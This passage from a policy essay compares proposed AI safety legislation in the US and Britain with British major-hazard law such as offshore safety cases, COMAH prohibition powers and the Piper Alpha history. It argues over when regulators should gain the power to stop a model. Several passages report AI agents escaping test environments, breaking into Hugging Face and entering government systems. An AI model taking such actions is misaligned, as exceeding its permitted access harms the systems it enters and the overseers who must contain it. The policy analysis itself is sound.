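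| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | No single industry | AI developers | Evidence of safety before release | Government, accountable to Parliament | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Results of periodic outside evaluations | Commerce Department | Only for an imminent catastrophe |
| SAFE AI Act | None named by its sponsors | Frontier developers | That models meet government standards | Commerce Department | Yes |
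| MONITOR Act | Licensing in general | Developers of advanced models | Results of independent verification | Commerce Department | Yes, no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | None named | Developers of advanced models | Results of independent verification | Commerce Department | Yes |
| British offshore law, for comparison | | Operators and rig owners | A safety case | Health and Safety Executive | Yes, no operation without acceptance |

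The proposals that name a model usually name nuclear power, aviation, banking or medicine, and seldom chemical plants or oil platforms. The clearest borrowing from offshore practice is the safety case, which Buhl and colleagues proposed for AI in 2024. Yet most of the gaps that the Commons committee found are ones that British law closed years ago for chemical plants and oil platforms.

| Gap in British AI law | Closest existing duty or power |
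|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable risk | HSE's limits on risk of death |
| No legal right of access to models | Inspectors' right to enter sites and demand documents |
| No independent verification | Independent verifier for offshore equipment |
| Weak controls on internal use and training | Chemical safety report before construction and before operation |
| No required safety evidence before release | Safety report or safety case |
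| No mandatory incident reporting | Duty to report major accidents |
| No power to stop | Prohibition of operation |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | None in chemical law; consent to release modified organisms is closer |
| Weak liability and redress | Mostly ordinary civil law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Whistleblowing law and offshore safety representatives |

Parliament could therefore draft much of an AI law from statutes that British inspectors already enforce, but it would still need new provisions for open weights and new evidence about what makes a model safe.

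### What would let an official stop a model?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this limit could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies. A narrow power would also make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons.

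The COMAH authority can prohibit operation if precautions are seriously deficient, without having to predict an imminent accident. An inspector can establish serious deficiency by finding that nobody has tested the alarms. Showing that 50 people are about to die is much harder, and by the time a regulator could do so, the AI model's weights may be public. A right of appeal would protect against abuse better than requiring such proof. British companies can challenge a prohibition notice before a tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force until the tribunal rules.

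### From disaster to law

The belief that safety law needs a disaster has plenty of support from the history of major hazards.

| Accident | Deaths | Law that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, June 1974 | 28 | British rules requiring hazardous sites to notify HSE, 1982 | 8 years |
| Seveso, July 1976 | None at the time | First Seveso Directive, June 1982 | 6 years |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Thousands | US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, October 1986 | Nearly 2 years |
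| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | 167 | Offshore safety case regulations, 1992 | 4 years |

On Piper Alpha, the day shift had removed a relief valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that night, the crew started the first one without knowing the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil, which fed the fire, and heat burst the gas pipelines. Many of the dead had waited for rescue in the living quarters as smoke came in.

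Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991 and issued the safety case regulations the next year. Operators of existing platforms had until late 1995 to get their cases accepted, so the system was not fully working until seven years after the fire.

But the ideas predated the fire. Chemical companies had been writing safety reports under British law since the mid-1980s, and in 1980 two members of an official committee had recommended moving offshore safety to HSE. The fire made ministers willing to act, and Cullen had a tested method to adapt. That may be partly why the law followed sooner than it did after Flixborough.

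Even a disaster does not always lead to a new regulatory regime. After the Texas City explosion, the industry adopted a standard on safety indicators, but Congress passed no new refinery safety law.

### Laws that did not wait

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, on which British major-hazard law rests, did not begin with a disaster. Ministers set up a committee under Lord Robens in 1970 to review workplace safety, and it reported in 1972. The resulting bill was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded. However, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work when Robens reported, so legislators had plenty of evidence of harm.

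The Canvey Island study, which gave HSE its limit for accidents that kill 50 people, was also not prompted by an accident there. The government requested it in 1976 after a dispute over plans for another oil refinery, and in 1978 HSE estimated the danger and called for improvements. But the Flixborough disaster was still recent, and the request led to a risk study and safer installations rather than a new statute.

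Genetic engineering is a stronger example of regulation that came before a disaster. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments. American guidelines followed in 1976 and British regulations in 1978, although no such experiment had hurt anyone. The scientists themselves had asked for restraint, and companies had little money at stake. In AI, some researchers and executives ask for regulation, but their companies have invested vast sums in moving quickly.

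Legislators have already acted on AI before a catastrophe. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025. But neither law makes a developer wait for an official to accept its safety evidence, as offshore operators must. Nuclear power is partial evidence that legislators can create powers that strong before a disaster. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before the United States had a commercial nuclear power station, but Hiroshima had already shown what the technology could do.

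### What the incidents of 2026 changed

American proposals became much stronger during 2026. In June, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

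In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By December, all three leading bills included a power to block models, and none would override stronger state laws. California also changed direction. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes state recommendations from November that California, instead of each developer, set baseline safety standards.

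Politicians gave the incidents as one reason for acting. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee cites agents that broke out of test environments and entered government systems, along with resignations and testimony from whistleblowers, as reasons for its inquiry.

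They have also changed drafts more than laws. The White House can move faster than Congress, but its arrangements are easy to abandon without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and they think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

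In Britain, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

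Major-hazard law already uses disclosure and independent checks, but an agreement among governments would not by itself give an inspector the right to enter a laboratory. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. This makes some sense because most leading developers are American or Chinese. But the European Community, with no more than ten members, took six years to adopt the first Seveso Directive after an accident on its own territory. Britain could meanwhile require any developer that sells there to report incidents and provide access to its models.

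Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants faster action, and in September it called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so the government would have to decide whether the same body should also handle catastrophic risk.

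### The case for waiting

Rules written early may target the wrong thing. California's compute threshold, for example, did not cover most of the Claude models released in the law's first year. Researchers still disagree even about how to calculate AI risk. A member of the House of Lords who dismissed the argument that it is too soon to legislate was therefore too confident in saying, in a June 2026 debate, that "we know exactly what we need to do" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

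Legislators can reduce this problem by starting with duties that developers can carry out whatever the main danger turns out to be, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and admitting inspectors. They can also relax rules later, as American officials did with genetic engineering when the experiments proved safer than feared. Giving the rules an expiry date would help, because an established regulator and the consultants who depend on it may resist any loosening.

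Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that AI companies would capture their regulators, and said the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow (SCL, a technology-law publisher). But waiting to regulate doesn't guarantee competition. Chi Onwurah, an MP who once worked for the communications regulator Ofcom, told the Commons that Britain had held back from regulating the internet to encourage innovation, and that large consolidated companies had mostly taken it over anyway (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Her example isn't proof, because the internet had other reasons to concentrate. A law that applies only to the few largest AI developers would still put very little burden on their rivals.

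Delay also has a cost. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could raise British output by as much as £38 billion each year, with the gains building up over a decade. On the highest estimate, a rule that delayed all these gains by one month would reduce output by about £3 billion a year. A review of new frontier models should cost much less, because businesses could keep adopting existing models during the review.

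### The case for acting first

Legislators could learn from Flixborough because the plant held a limited amount of cyclohexane. An engineered pathogen has no such limit, so the first accident could be far larger than any they have learned from. Sceptics can fairly reply that this argument would justify almost any restriction, since someone can always imagine a worse disaster.

Agents have already escaped from tests and entered outside systems, so strict rules on containment respond to events that have happened. The evidence that AI adds to the danger from pathogens is weaker, because the 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, though the models it tested are now old. A regulator could require testing and secure storage of weights now, and reserve a ban on release for models that give substantial help with pathogens.

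The other argument for acting early is that a regime takes time to build. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently each released a new model about every 11 weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about seven models in those 18 months. If Congress waited for a disaster, then took as long to pass a law as it did after Bhopal and allowed the same 18 months, the developer would release about 16 models between the disaster and the date the measures took effect.

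Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, uses social media as an example of what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. Social media's harms built up gradually, so the comparison illustrates political delay better than sudden accidents.

### What a regime needs before it starts

A statute achieves little without people who can apply it. A government inspector visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire, but Cullen judged the inspection too superficial to be much use as a test of the platform's safety. An AI regulator would need specialists in place before it received its first safety case. Britain already has many such specialists at the AI Security Institute, but developers might be less open with the institute if it became a regulator. A separate regulator could make the legal decisions and take technical advice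 from the institute, much as planning authorities rely on HSE for advice.

Money is a smaller obstacle. If the 24 assessors estimated earlier each cost £500,000 a year, the total would be £12 million, or £2.4 million for each of five developers. The authority should collect this from developers as a fee, as HSE does, and choose the assessors itself. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, an evaluator paid in full for an honest verdict could still worry about being hired again.

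The authority would also need data before it could set sensible limits. It could begin by collecting incident reports, the number of agent runs and the results of standard tests, in the same form from every developer. Agreeing on methods will take longer, and the six months that *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* allows for a hazard scale seem optimistic. Officials could treat the first safety cases as a trial and tell developers what is missing before acceptance becomes compulsory.

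The power to stop a model shouldn't wait for that trial to finish, but it needs its own preparation. Bureau of AI warns that an emergency power depends on knowing what evidence triggers it, who may use it and whether anyone has tested the shutdown. Governments and developers could test a shutdown now, on a model that no hospital depends on, while legislators still debate the bill.
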